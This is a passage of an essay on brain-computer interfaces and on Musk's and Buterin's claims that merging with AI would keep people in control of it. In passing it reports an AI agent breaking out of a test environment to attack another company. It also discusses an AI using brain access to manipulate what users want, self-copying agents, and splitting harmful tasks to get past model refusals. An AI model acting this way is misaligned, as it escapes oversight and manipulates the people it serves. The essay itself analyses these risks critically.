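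The three pairs destroyed 83%, 25% and 37.5% of the rockets. They destroyed none when the researchers turned the coil so that its pulse could not move the hand. The best pair also shot down 37.5% of the supply planes. Each trial carried at most one bit (fire or don't fire), and a safety rule kept pulses at least 20 seconds apart, which limited the link to 0.05 bits a second. The receivers didn't need to know anything about rockets, because the pulse only made their hands twitch.

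*Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* (Grau, Ginhoux et al., 2014) describes an experiment that sent the words "hola" and "ciao" in binary from India to France. The sender imagined moving their hands for a 1 and their feet for a 0. In Strasbourg, a robot held a magnetic coil against the back of the receiver's head. A pulse at one angle made the receiver see a flash, which stood for 1, and a pulse at right angles to that produced no flash, which stood for 0. The receiver said aloud whether they had seen a flash.

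Each word took 20 bits, five for each letter, and the researchers sent seven copies, or 140 bits. At two bits a minute, a four-letter greeting took about 70 minutes. The error rates were 11% for the first word and 4% for the second. With 11% of bits wrong, a single copy would arrive intact only about one time in ten:

0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.10

If the errors are independent, a majority vote among seven copies of each bit gets all 20 bits right more than 90% of the time. Grau and colleagues call the exchange mind-to-mind transmission because both people were conscious of the signals. But the sender was following targets on a screen, and the researchers had scrambled the bits, so the receiver could not have recognised a greeting in the flashes.

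In *BrainNet* (2019), Jiang, Stocco and colleagues connected three people at a time to play a game like Tetris. Two senders could see a falling block and the gap beneath it. The receiver, who could see only the block, had to decide whether to rotate it. Each sender answered yes or no by attending to one of two lights that flashed at different rates, and the rhythm of the sender's visual cortex showed which. The receiver saw a flash for yes and nothing for no. The two senders' pulses came eight seconds apart, and the receiver then answered using the same kind of lights. The senders saw the result and could advise again before the block landed.

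Five groups played 16 trials each and got 81% right, when guessing would have given 50%. Jiang and colleagues made one sender in each group unreliable by transmitting the wrong answer in ten of the 16 trials, and receivers learned to follow the other sender. They also measured how much of each sender's decision showed up in the receiver's. Out of a maximum of one bit, the reliable senders averaged 0.34 and the unreliable ones 0.05. They acknowledge that human systems up to and including theirs had passed only one bit at each step.

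The University of Washington group and others also tried different methods, but the messages were no larger. In *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind*, one person answered yes or no through brain signals while another tried to identify an object from a list. In *Non-invasive transmission of sensorimotor information in humans*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2017) used focused ultrasound to stimulate the brain area for either the left or the right hand. *Direct Communication Between Brains*, a 2021 review, describes even the more complex applications as binary.

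In Grau's experiment the message was a word, and in the other human experiments the sender could have given it in one word, such as "fire", "left" or "rotate". The people who received flashes had to know in advance what a flash meant, and prompts on the BrainNet screen reminded them whose advice was arriving. The researchers bypassed the mouth and ears, but they replaced speech with a much smaller code.

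### Linked rats and monkeys

Miguel Nicolelis's laboratory at Duke University linked pairs of rats through implanted electrodes, which researchers could not justify putting into healthy people. *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information* (Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment. One rat saw a light come on above one of two levers and pressed that lever. A computer compared the firing in that rat's motor cortex with a stored template and converted the difference into electrical pulses in the motor cortex of a second rat. The second rat had the same levers but no light.

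The second rat chose correctly 64.3% of the time. In another task, the first rat used its whiskers to feel whether an opening was wide or narrow, and the second chose correctly 62.3% of the time. If the two options are equally likely and errors fall equally on both, the information in each trial is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the proportion of correct choices. That gives about 0.06 bits for the levers and 0.04 for the whiskers, so even with ideal coding, one full bit would take about 17 presses of the lever. The receiving rats had also learned beforehand that a train of pulses meant one lever and a single pulse the other.

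Nicolelis said that the link carried "only a signal that represents a decision", according to Duke Health's *Brain-to-brain interface allows transmission of tactile and motor information between rats*. He also said that the researchers were creating a single nervous system out of two brains. Some neurons in the receiving rat's cortex had come to respond to both rats' whiskers, which is good evidence that a brain can adapt to a new source of signals. But the link carried only a twentieth of a bit per trial, which is weak support for calling the two brains a single nervous system.

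Two years later, Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues (2015), in *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains*, passed one of two pulse patterns along a chain of three rats and back to the first. All four steps worked 35% of the time, against 6.25% by chance, which implies about 77% success at each step. Between rats, a computer classified the brain activity as one of the two patterns and sent a new copy of that pattern, so only the choice between the two could get through. Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015), in *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, combined signals from two or three monkeys to move one virtual arm, but did not stimulate the monkeys' brains.

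One animal experiment may have come closer to sharing content. According to *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation*, Deadwyler and colleagues recorded activity from the hippocampus of rats doing a short-term memory task and transmitted it to untrained rats, which then did better at the task. Theodore Berger, Kernel's first scientific partner, was a co-author. The result suggests that different rats share part of the neural code, but it doesn't show that the untrained rats remembered anything the first rats had experienced.

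### Reading meaning from brain scans

Reading from the brain has advanced much further than writing to it. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin decoded continuous language with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. Participants first listened to hours of podcasts in the scanner. A language model then generated possible next words, and a second model predicted how the participant's brain would respond to each. The decoder kept the words whose predicted responses best matched the scan.

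UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023) describes a decoder that produced the gist of a story rather than a transcript. Physics World reported that the decoder also worked when people imagined telling a story or watched silent films.

By 2025 Tang and Huth could adapt a decoder to a new person with one hour of training instead of 16, according to Airhart's *AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia* (2025). The person could spend that hour watching silent films. Huth concluded that what they were decoding "isn't actually language" but something above it, according to Scientific Frontline's *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People with Aphasia* (2025). A method called "mind captioning" supports this view. It produces text from the brain activity of people watching or imagining videos, without depending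 on the brain's language centres, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain Decoder Translates Visual Thoughts Into Text*.

These results are the best evidence that some of the content of thought can be separated from words, but there is another possible explanation. A reviewer of *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI* pointed out that people may picture a scene while they read about it, or silently name what they see. Their brain activity would then overlap even if the brain had no abstract code for both. According to the article's 2026 version, decoders also always do worse on a medium they were not trained on, which would not happen if pictures and sentences produced exactly the same pattern.

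Decoding also loses a great deal. Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* describes a woman saying that she is a waitress at an ice cream parlour and doesn't know what she wants, only that it isn't this. The decoder's version had someone in a boring job who disliked taking orders. It left out the ice cream parlour and her uncertainty about what she wanted. By Urban's standard, this is a bigger bucket than the words she used. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) similarly reports that sentences rich in meaning are harder to decode. A wordless channel would be most useful for those sentences.

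### Inner speech

Implanted electrodes can detect words that people say only to themselves. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people who had ALS or had survived a stroke. Silently saying a word produced a weaker version of the brain activity produced by trying to say it aloud. A real-time decoder got 14% to 33% of words wrong for three participants with a 50-word vocabulary, and 26% to 54% wrong for two participants with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

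Decoding inner speech could spare paralysed people the effort of trying to speak. But inner speech is already language, so anyone using it has already compressed their thoughts into words, which is the step Musk wants to avoid.

Kunz and colleagues also looked for words they had not asked anyone to say. A woman memorised sequences of three arrows, and the researchers could decode the directions from a speech area of her brain. The signal was stronger when she remembered the arrows in words instead of as an image. Two other participants counted coloured shapes, and the decoded numbers rose as they counted. But when the researchers asked people to think about something like a favourite food or a film quotation, the decoded sentences were mostly gibberish.

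The counting experiment shows that keeping unsent thoughts private, as Musk promised Urban, would take deliberate design. Kunz and colleagues tested two such designs with some success. A decoder trained to treat inner speech as silence largely ignored it, and a system that started decoding only after the user thought of a keyword recognised that keyword correctly in 98.75% of tests. The gibberish is harder to interpret, because the participants' thoughts may not have been in words, or the motor cortex may be the wrong place to look for them.

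### Translating between two brains

Telepathy would also need a way to convert one person's patterns into another's. Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, explain why this is difficult and how far it is possible. People have much the same set of specialised brain regions, but the exact arrangement differs from one person to the next. To match them up, the researchers have several people listen to the same stories or watch the same silent films, and fit a converter that predicts one brain's responses from the others'. They then combine it with a model that already predicts how the other brains respond to a story:

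new person's model = reference model × converter

Each term is a table of weights, so multiplying them maps the story to the reference brains and then to the new one. In tests on four people, this method predicted a new person's responses better than a model that used only the same small amount of that person's own data.

The converter is a real translation between brains, but a coarse one. Each point in these scans is a cube 2.6 millimetres wide. At Urban's figure of 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of cortex, it would hold

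2.6³ × 40,000 ≈ 700,000 neurons

and the scanner takes one reading every two seconds. Two people's cubes can rise and fall together while the neurons inside them do quite different things.

Larger studies suggest that some common structure extends across many people. Wang (2025) mapped recordings from 159 people in four languages into a single space of meanings. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, used data from 723 people who read or listened in three languages, and their model could decode words that were not in its training data. In Wang's system, however, the common space came from a language model, so the link between brains still depended on language.

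*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that people see similar relationships among pictures and among the captions that describe them, which hints at what brains might have in common without language. Two people's brains could therefore use different patterns for a dog, while both people still judge it to be more like a wolf than a teapot. With enough such relationships, software could match one person's concepts to the other's, at least for things they both know.

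### Why writing lags behind reading

A decoder can succeed with a fragment of the signal because software fills in the rest. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026), an extreme example, recovers only a few cues about content from scalp recordings and then rebuilds a sentence around them. Researchers can also check a decoder's output against the story they played, but if they wrote a concept into someone's brain, they would have to ask the person to describe the experience in words.

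Writing also requires much more detail. Many different firing patterns among 700,000 neurons could produce the same reading on a scan, so the reading isn't enough to determine which neurons a device should stimulate. Scientists also don't agree on where a device should write. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) notes that the brain has no clearly marked regions for concepts and that scientists still dispute how it represents them. Rao and colleagues expected brain-to-brain links in the near future to carry only sights, sounds and movements, because neuroscientists understand these far better than abstract ideas. Roeder and colleagues tested a much cruder kind of writing that used fixed patterns, and even that sometimes made memory worse.

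Sharing Musk's bouquet may not require writing anything to the second person's brain. If software could reconstruct the picture in Musk's mind, it could display it on a screen, and the other person could look at it without an implant. Urban imagines designers using such software, which would be a remarkable tool.

### Whether words copy thoughts or complete them

Rao and colleagues make a case for wordless communication that doesn't depend on Musk's engineering. They point out that a violinist can't just tell a beginner how to place the fingers, because the violinist isn't conscious of much of that knowledge. Good teachers struggle to put abstract ideas into words, and most people have trouble expressing their feelings. On this view, words capture only part of a thought, and a better channel would convey more of it.

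The opposing view is that putting a thought into words is often part of having it. The waitress in Huth's test story hesitates and starts again before she arrives at "I don't know where I want to be but I know it's not that". A copy of her brain activity from a few seconds earlier might have conveyed unease, but she had not yet reached the conclusion. Musk conceded to Fridman that using few words can be healthy, which fits this view. Even an "uncompressed" link would have to select the activity that belongs to the idea, since the sender's brain is also dealing with an itch, a noise outside and the time of day.

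Both views can be right about different thoughts. A picture or a mood may be fairly complete before anyone describes it, but an argument or a promise hardly exists until someone has put it into words. An AI model acting on a person's behalf would mostly need thoughts that depend on words in this way.

A receiver would have to interpret even a perfect copy of the sender's brain pattern through their own experience. Urban makes the same complaint about language, because a listener understands "scary" through their own experience of horror films. Tang and Huth's converter works because both people have seen the same films. It has no shared experience to match when a thought depends on a kitchen that only one of them remembers. The sender could also transmit the memory of the kitchen, but that memory would depend on other memories.

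To test how much a direct link adds, a sender could look at one of 50 similar faces while a receiver tries to pick it out, first from the sender's best description and then from the link. If the receiver did better with the link in the same amount of time, the link would be carrying something that words leave out. The human experiments so far could not have shown this, because the sender never had more than two signals to choose from.

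## Whether a faster link would keep people in control of AI

Musk's argument that a faster link would make AI safe has three steps. First, the link would make an AI part of the person using it. Second, an AI that was part of someone would share that person's goals. Third, billions of people with such AIs would hold one another in check. Any step could fail on its own. An AI's answers might feel like a person's own thoughts even if the AI had different goals, and billions of AIs that shared their owners' goals could still fight on behalf of owners who hated each other.

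### Buterin's case for human superintelligence

The best defence of merging comes from outside the BCI companies. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made it in a 2023 essay and has developed it since. He expects AI to improve much faster than people do. In 2024 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this could end badly in three ways: AI might kill everyone, a totalitarian government might use it to take control, or, even if people avoided both, they might end up as pets with no say in the future. Buterin thinks some kind of superintelligence will run the world, so he would like it to be human.

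In 2023 he considered two alternatives. One was to let a single international body build superintelligence, but in all nine small Twitter polls he had run, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to a monopoly by any one group. The other was to have many competing AIs, which he thought would be unstable and might leave people as pets anyway.

He proposed increasingly close cooperation between people and machines instead. His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), is named after his term for speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. It describes three stages of this cooperation. Developers should first build AI as tools and avoid highly autonomous agents. They should then use virtual reality, sensors that pick up muscle signals, and BCIs to tighten the feedback between people and AI. Eventually, superintelligence would closely combine people and AI.

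Buterin expects BCIs to cut the time a person and a machine take to respond to each other from seconds to milliseconds. If people can give feedback at every step, developers have less reason to leave the planning to AI, and an AI has fewer chances to carry out a plan that nobody would approve. This version of the argument doesn't require anyone to feel that an AI is part of them.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a company's AI is about to act and a person could check its plan first. The check is worth the delay if

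p × L > c × (h + s)

Here p is the chance that the person catches a mistake, L is what the mistake would cost the company, and c is the cost of each second of delay. The person spends h seconds thinking and s seconds exchanging information with the machine. If a mistake would cost $12,000 and the person catches one mistake in every 1,000 checks, each check is worth $12. If each second of delay costs $1, and the person thinks for ten seconds and types for five, the check costs $15 and the company skips it. An instant link would cut the cost to $10, so the company would keep the person involved.

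The figures are invented, but they show that a faster link could give people more control even if it didn't change how people thought or the AI's goals.

### When the person is the slowest part

When Urban objected that people with implants would still think far more slowly than computers, Musk replied that more bandwidth was "directionally correct". He is right in the example, where the link saves five seconds, but the person still needs ten seconds to think. If a later AI made only a tenth as many of the mistakes a person could catch, each check would be worth $1.20. Those ten seconds of thinking would cost more than that, so the company would skip the check even if the link were instant.

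Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, made the same objection with an analogy. Nobody who wanted to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would build a plane around a bird, because the bird would only slow it down. Wiblin expected the pressures that make businesses and governments adopt AI to make them drop the human part as well.

Buterin replied that intelligence, unlike flight, is not easy to specify. Engineers can improve a plane without understanding society, but success in the world often depends on political skill. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's theory that human intelligence evolved mainly because people had to deceive each other and detect deception. He added that AI is already something like a plane built around a bird, because developers train it on terabytes of text and video made by people.

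The point about politics suggests that people may stay useful longer in negotiation than in calculation, though it gives no reason to think AI couldn't learn to negotiate. The point about training data supports Wiblin's argument more than Buterin's, because if an AI can learn what is useful about people from what they have written and filmed, it doesn't need to keep a person attached. Buterin accepted that competition might eventually favour beings that were less and less conscious. He had also said that in a competitive world, whoever handed every decision to AI would win, which would be as true of merged people as of anyone else.

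Recent mathematics offers some evidence that people still contribute when they work with AI. *Cyborg Takeover* (Soundar and alkjash, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Soundar and alkjash had expected OpenAI to prove it first, because it has a professional mathematics team and mathematicians generally consider its models stronger at research. One proof isn't enough to establish how much Alpöge contributed, but it suggests that the right person can still make a difference. The proof didn't depend on a brain implant, which suggests that the difference comes from what the person knows.

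Governments could use the law to keep people involved. Wiblin thought a ban on AI that works without people would be hard to achieve. *d/acc* suggests the milder measure of making users liable for the damage their AI causes. Buterin thinks this would encourage developers to build "mecha suits for the human mind" that respond regularly to their users. If liability raised the company's cost for a mistake in the example from $12,000 to $120,000, each check would be worth $120, and the company would want it even if the person had to type. An implant would matter again only if AI improved until the check was worth between $10 and $15.

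Competition also puts pressure on individuals to get brain implants. According to a feature reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the TED conference in 2026 that a colleague would get a brain chip first and others would hold out for a while before giving in. He may be right about how implants would spread, but someone who gets one to keep up with a colleague gains no control over AI, and any advantage over colleagues would disappear once everyone had one.

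### From speed to integration

Musk says that AI will remain separate from people if the link is slow. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers discuss when a tool becomes part of a mind. They imagine two people on their way to a museum. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. It qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there.

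If "The Extended Mind" is right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, an AI could be part of someone's mind too, and Musk's claim that people with phones are already cyborgs sounds less strange. But Otto turns the pages by hand, and the notebook counts because it is reliable, available and trusted. Making it 1,000 times faster would hardly make it more a part of him. On this account, people don't need an implant to merge with AI, and someone who rejects the account could think of an implant as a very fast connection to something outside the mind.

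Otto's trust also makes him vulnerable. If a stranger changed the address in the notebook, he would walk to the wrong street. The user of an AI that met the same standard would accept its answers as readily as their own memories. People have to question an AI's answers to keep control of it, so the more completely it becomes part of them, the less able they are to supervise it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that implants could integrate people with machines deeply enough to matter. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that brain surgery is risky for healthy people, who can get most of the same benefits from devices outside the body. He also argued that sending more data into the brain would not make anyone think much faster unless engineers upgraded the parts that make sense of the data, which are most of the brain. In his view, anyone who could build such an upgrade could build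 an artificial mind and would not need to implant it.

Bostrom's medical objection still applies to implants, though headsets may avoid it. His objection about the brain's own processing has held up better, and it fits Zheng and Meister's evidence that thinking is slow. A supporter of merging could reply that the AI would do the thinking elsewhere and send only its conclusions to the brain. That is easier to build, but the person would still have to decide whether to believe those conclusions, as they would with a very good adviser.

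In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that even if integration succeeded, the enhanced person might not be the one who chose the enhancement. Some theories hold that a person survives as long as their brain does, and others that they survive as long as the pattern of their memories and thoughts continues. A drastic enough enhancement could end the person on either view. If computer chips can't support consciousness, replacing enough of the brain with them might leave no conscious being.

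Clark and Chalmers's example suggests that merging need not be so drastic, since Otto gains a notebook without losing any of his brain. They also allow that conscious experience may remain inside the head even if memory and belief extend beyond it. An implant like the N1 likewise adds to the brain without replacing it. Schneider's warning applies most strongly to uploading, which Buterin mentioned in 2023 as a possible later stage, and to a merger in which AI does nearly all the thinking. In such a merger, people would lose control even if the original person survived, because the AI would make the decisions.

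### From integration to shared goals

Musk expects an AI joined to the brain to serve people as the cortex serves the limbic system. His main example on the Lex Fridman Podcast was sex. He said the cortex puts enormous effort into satisfying the desire for it, although people today mostly have sex for pleasure and only occasionally to have children. The desire evolved because it led to reproduction, but people have found ways to satisfy it without reproducing. There is nothing wrong with that, but an AI that served human desires in the same way might make people feel they had friendship, achievement or safety when they didn't.

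The example also raises the problem of what people desire. Fridman said that people want power, and Musk replied that this probably came from the limbic system too. Fridman added that they want to relieve suffering, and Musk said that not everybody does. An AI that took its goals from its user would therefore be as dangerous as that user. Buterin accepts this in *d/acc*, saying that a mecha suit for the mind would do nothing catastrophic unless its user wanted it to.

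Some users will want AI to help them cause harm. Soundar and alkjash argue that people working very closely with AI will probably become dangerous before AI does by itself, and that safety measures designed for AI alone won't be enough. They label their post "paranoid speculation", but the idea is worth taking seriously because a person can get around a model's refusal to do a harmful task by dividing it into parts that look harmless and combining the results. A faster link would make this easier.

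An AI can fail people because it doesn't know what they want, or because it knows and pursues something else. A faster link would help only with the first problem. In the second case, the AI could use what it learned through the link to win its user's consent, as a con artist uses knowledge of a victim's wishes.

Supporters can reply that brain data could change an AI's goals if developers used it in training. Pugnet (2026), in *Phase Lock*, a manifesto on BCIs, contrasts "alignment-by-control", which restrains AI from outside, with "alignment-by-integration", which connects it directly to human values and intentions. According to the manifesto, BCIs would increase bandwidth, help developers copy the design of the brain, and provide training data from which AI could learn values directly instead of inferring them from what people write and make.

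Ball had suggested something similar in Hyperdimensional. People do many things well without being able to explain how, and AI can't learn this tacit knowledge from text if nobody has written it down. He thought an AI with enough brain data might be able to describe its user's desires better than the user could.

Using brain recordings to train AI is more promising than relying on speed, because an AI acquires much of its behaviour during training. People who rate a model's answers may prefer one that flatters them, and a recording might reveal doubts that are missing from their ratings. But brain activity reflects all kinds of wants. A smoker's brain contains both the craving for a cigarette and the wish to quit, and a recording of both doesn't show which one an AI should serve. A model trained to produce signs of approval in the brain might also learn to please people instead of helping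 them.

Researchers could test whether brain data adds anything by training one model on people's words and choices and another on the same material plus recordings of their brains. They could then compare how accurately each model predicted which decisions those people still agreed with a month later. If the model trained with brain recordings did better, the result would support Pugnet's case for using brain data to train AI, but not the claim that everyone needs a link. Conduit recorded thousands of volunteers who wore headsets only temporarily. An AI that learned better values from volunteers like these could serve people who had never worn one.

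### A link that writes to the brain

An AI's answers could feel like a person's own thoughts only if the link also sent signals into the brain. The AI, or whoever ran it, could then influence what the person wanted.

In Wait But Why, Ramez Naam imagined asking Siri to put him to sleep until 7:30, make him hungry around noon and turn down his sugar cravings. Many people would like that, but a device that can turn cravings down can presumably also turn them up, and a food company would pay to have that done.

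Musk hopes that people will be a "source of will" for an AI that tries to make their limbic systems happy. An AI that could stimulate the limbic system directly would be a serious problem for this hope, because it could make people's limbic systems happy without doing anything else they had asked for. It could also replace a difficult desire with one that was easier to satisfy, and would then be choosing the goals that people gave it.

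Urban worried mostly about hackers, but the company that made the device would already have access to it. It could add a faint sense of satisfaction whenever a user accepted the AI's suggestion, and increase it a little with each update. Users might honestly report that the AI kept getting better at knowing what they wanted. A survey of users would therefore miss the change, and a regulator would need to inspect the device's stimulation records to detect it.

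Buterin recognised in 2023 that BCIs could read and write people's minds. He concluded that a security-focused open-source movement should take a leading role in developing them, rather than venture-funded companies with secret technology. So far, Neuralink, Merge Labs and their rivals, all private companies, have led development instead, and Merge Labs' largest investor is an AI company.

He also argued that all the dangers of augmentation are worse with superintelligent AI that operates independently. That may be true of a war between people and AI, but it is doubtful for manipulation, because an independent AI has to persuade people through what they see and hear. They can look away, ask a friend or wait before deciding. Someone whose desire for a product came through an implant might see no reason to do any of these.

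Today's brain stimulation is far too crude to give anyone an opinion, but a device precise enough to put useful thoughts in someone's head could also put unwanted ones there. A read-only link, of the kind Altman said he might want, would avoid most of this danger but also rule out the symbiosis Musk described.

### From many joined people to a balance of power

Suppose every AI did share its user's goals. The last step in Musk's argument is that billions of people joined with AI would keep each other in check, as a population of Supermen would restrain a bad one. Ball offers some support for this in Hyperdimensional. He expects everyone eventually to have the equivalent of a 1,000-person company of AI workers, and he quotes Alexis de Tocqueville's observation that equality weakens each individual while encouraging everyone's ambitions. A person with 1,000 AI workers is less of a threat when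 everyone else has them too.

Whether this keeps the peace depends on whether attack or defence is easier. *d/acc* argues that decentralised societies do well when defence is easy. When attack is easy, they face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who offers protection and never gives up power. To see why, imagine a billion joined people, of whom one in a million tries to cause a catastrophe each year. That makes 1,000 attempts. If defenders have a 99.9% chance of stopping each one, their chance of stopping them all is

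0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Even with such good defences, a catastrophe within the year would be more likely than not. The other Supermen can help only if they arrive in time. Buterin therefore wants people to develop better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is harder to attack. These would help whether or not anyone merged with AI.

Equality is also hard to preserve. Ethereum's developers tried to keep any single program from running most of the network, and it took deliberate work to reduce the share of the most popular one, Prysm, from more than 70% to less than 45%. In 2023, Buterin used this experience to argue that a balance among competing AIs would be unstable, especially if the strongest AI could improve itself and pull ahead. A balance among people joined to those AIs would be unstable too, because those with the strongest AI would have the most power. If a billion people used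 the same model through the same company's implants, one faulty or malicious update could affect them all at once.

Distributing AI widely doesn't require implants, and Musk first tried to do it through OpenAI. Tim Urban wrote on Wait But Why that OpenAI originally planned to publish its discoveries so that thousands of other developers would be close to success when the first powerful AI arrived. He acknowledged that this would help malicious developers too, and Buterin told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI was no longer open by any standard definition.

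Buterin now favours exempting AI from regulation if it runs on ordinary consumer hardware. People can use such a model with private data and adapt it to their needs, and no company can take it away or change it without their consent. A Neuralink implant offers much less independence. It would also probably reach rich people first, which would make power less equal while it remained expensive.

Implants could still help people use the AI they had. Someone who owns a powerful model but can't direct it well can't compete with someone who can. Ball, however, thought that merging might require only a breakthrough in user interface design.

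### The timing problem

Musk told Urban in 2017 that people should not develop superintelligence too far before they could merge with it. AI has since advanced much faster than the technology for merging with it. By November 2026, AI systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and an AI agent had broken out of a test environment to attack another company. At that point, just over 30 people had a Neuralink implant, all of them in trials for people with severe disabilities.

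For "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes", as Musk put it, that number would have to double about 25 times just to reach the first billion:

30 × 2²⁵ ≈ 1 billion

If the number of patients with the implant doubled every year, it would reach that level around 2051. It grew by about half in the ten months to November 2026. Musk's condition for implanting healthy people, that thousands of patients should first have used the device for years, is also far from being met. Six yearly doublings would bring the total to about 1,900 in late 2032, and the years of observation would come after that.

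Buterin considers timing the most compelling argument against his 2023 essay. In *d/acc*, published in January 2025, he summarises it as the view that artificial general intelligence may be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. That would put them in 2028 and 2031. Even if Neuralink doubled its number of patients every year, it would still have fewer than 2,000 in 2031.

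Devices outside the skull could spread much faster than implants. *Most Frontier Employee Work in 2028 Will Be Done Through Brain-Computer Interfaces* (programjames, 2026) bases its forecast partly on new magnetic sensors. Magnetic fields pass through the skull more easily than electric ones, and the sensors no longer need the superconducting equipment that brain scanners have traditionally used. But they remain extremely expensive, so rich employers would get them first. Because the sensors can only read brain activity, they might help those employers' workers give an AI instructions more quickly, but they wouldn't make the AI part of the workers or give anyone else more control over it.

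Another possibility is to slow AI down. If liability proves too weak, Buterin would like governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He thinks a year of emergency work could achieve as much as a century of complacency. In one design, every industrial AI machine would contain a chip that let it run only if three international bodies signed an approval each week. The bodies could not approve one machine without approving all the others.

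A pause of a year or two in AI development could be very valuable, but it would be too short for Merge Labs to finish its work, which the company expects to take decades. Governments could use the pause to work on making AI safe without merging.

In February 2026 Buterin criticised a developer who had described an AI agent that could earn money, improve itself and copy itself without human help. According to ForkLog, he warned that as AI became more powerful, building such agents would raise the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome". Developers can follow his advice now, without a pause or an implant, by building AI that waits for typed or spoken human instructions.

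AI might also speed up the invention of a better brain link, but an AI that could design a safe two-way interface for the whole brain within a few years would be far better at neuroscience than the people checking its work. They would have to trust the AI's design before they had the device that was meant to make the AI trustworthy.

Pugnet thinks that controlling AI from outside can work for the next few years, but that only integration will work in the long run. On that view, people have a brief period to settle the terms of the merger before AI becomes too powerful to steer. Control from outside would have to work throughout that period, while AI grew more capable and almost nobody had a link. Making AI safe without merging is therefore the urgent work, even for those who believe in merging.

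## What the merger story takes from the idea of a global brain

Long before anyone offered a brain link as protection from AI, a few scientists proposed one as the next step in evolution. It would connect people to each other, and humanity might come to think as a whole. The founders of BCI companies and their admirers have since repeated many of these ideas. In a few cases their source is documented, but in most the only evidence of borrowing is the similarity to the earlier proposals.

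### Early proposals to join nervous systems

*The Cybernetic Manifesto*, written in October 1989 by the computer scientist Valentin Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn, describes evolution as a series of "metasystem transitions". In each transition, separate systems combine and a new level of control emerges above them, as when single cells formed bodies. Turchin and Joslyn thought people were going through the same change as they combined into societies. They compared language to a nervous system because it carries messages between people and preserves what earlier generations learned.

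Turchin and Joslyn expected this integration to continue in width, towards a world government, and in depth, with some people connecting their nervous systems directly to become "human super-beings" and gain immortality. They regarded a person as a form of organisation that might survive even if all its material were replaced, and they thought it a shame that people forget things when computers can store so much. *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*, a companion page from their project, describes hypothetical hybrids in which the border between brain and computer no longer matters.

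One passage of the manifesto resembles the modern warning about being left behind. Because joining would be voluntary, Turchin and Joslyn expected only a small part of humanity to do it. The rest would live on as "human plankton", unable to compete with those who joined for control of the universe. AI plays no part in this competition, so the passage is closer to Dean Ball's fear that enhanced people will outcompete everyone else than to Musk's fear of machines.

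Turchin and Joslyn also worried that integration could crush freedom, as totalitarian states do. They were reassured that cells go on feeding and dividing after they become part of a body, and reasoned that people could likewise go on making free choices inside a super-being. The comparison is less reassuring than they thought, because a body depends partly on its cells having lost freedoms that single-celled creatures keep. Most neurons in an adult brain no longer divide, and the body destroys many cells that divide when they shouldn't.

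A similar idea reached American science policy in 2002, in *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation. According to CNET, it discussed "local groups of linked enhanced individuals" and "a global collective intelligence". Roco and Bainbridge suggested that humanity might become "like a single, transcendent nervous system" and that the century could end in world peace and universal prosperity. Wells had hoped that a shared encyclopaedia would bring peace. Both hopes leave out conflicts between people who understand each other well but want the same land.

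The two proposals are slightly connected. Joslyn posted the manifesto and related documents to a mailing list in the autumn of 1989. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen, who had been developing a very similar philosophy, replied with detailed comments. He later helped run the project. A 2002 message to the ba-unrev-talk mailing list noted that the project's website had added the American report to its references on the global brain. Heylighen's circle evidently saw the report as related to their own work, but that doesn't mean Roco and Bainbridge borrowed from them.

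### What Banks, Naam and Kurzweil supplied

The merger story's clearest borrowing is the term "neural lace", which Musk took from Iain M. Banks's science fiction without adopting the novels' politics. Banks's Culture is a civilisation run by vastly intelligent machines called Minds. Its human citizens can have neural laces and live long, pleasant lives, but the Minds make most of the important decisions, and the people are safe because the Minds are kind to them. Even people with neural laces are therefore in the position that Musk compares to being a house cat.

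Ramez Naam's influence is easier to trace. In his *Nexus* novels, a nanotechnology drug links people's minds. According to Tim Urban's account in Wait But Why, one member of Neuralink's team admitted that he and his colleagues were dreamers, many of them drawn to the field by science fiction, and sent Urban to Naam. Urban then quoted Naam's view that people who could think together would speed up science and change public debate as much as e-mail, blogs and Twitter had. Naam's idea thus entered the first full account of Neuralink on an employee's recommendation, while the company's engineers were working on electrodes.

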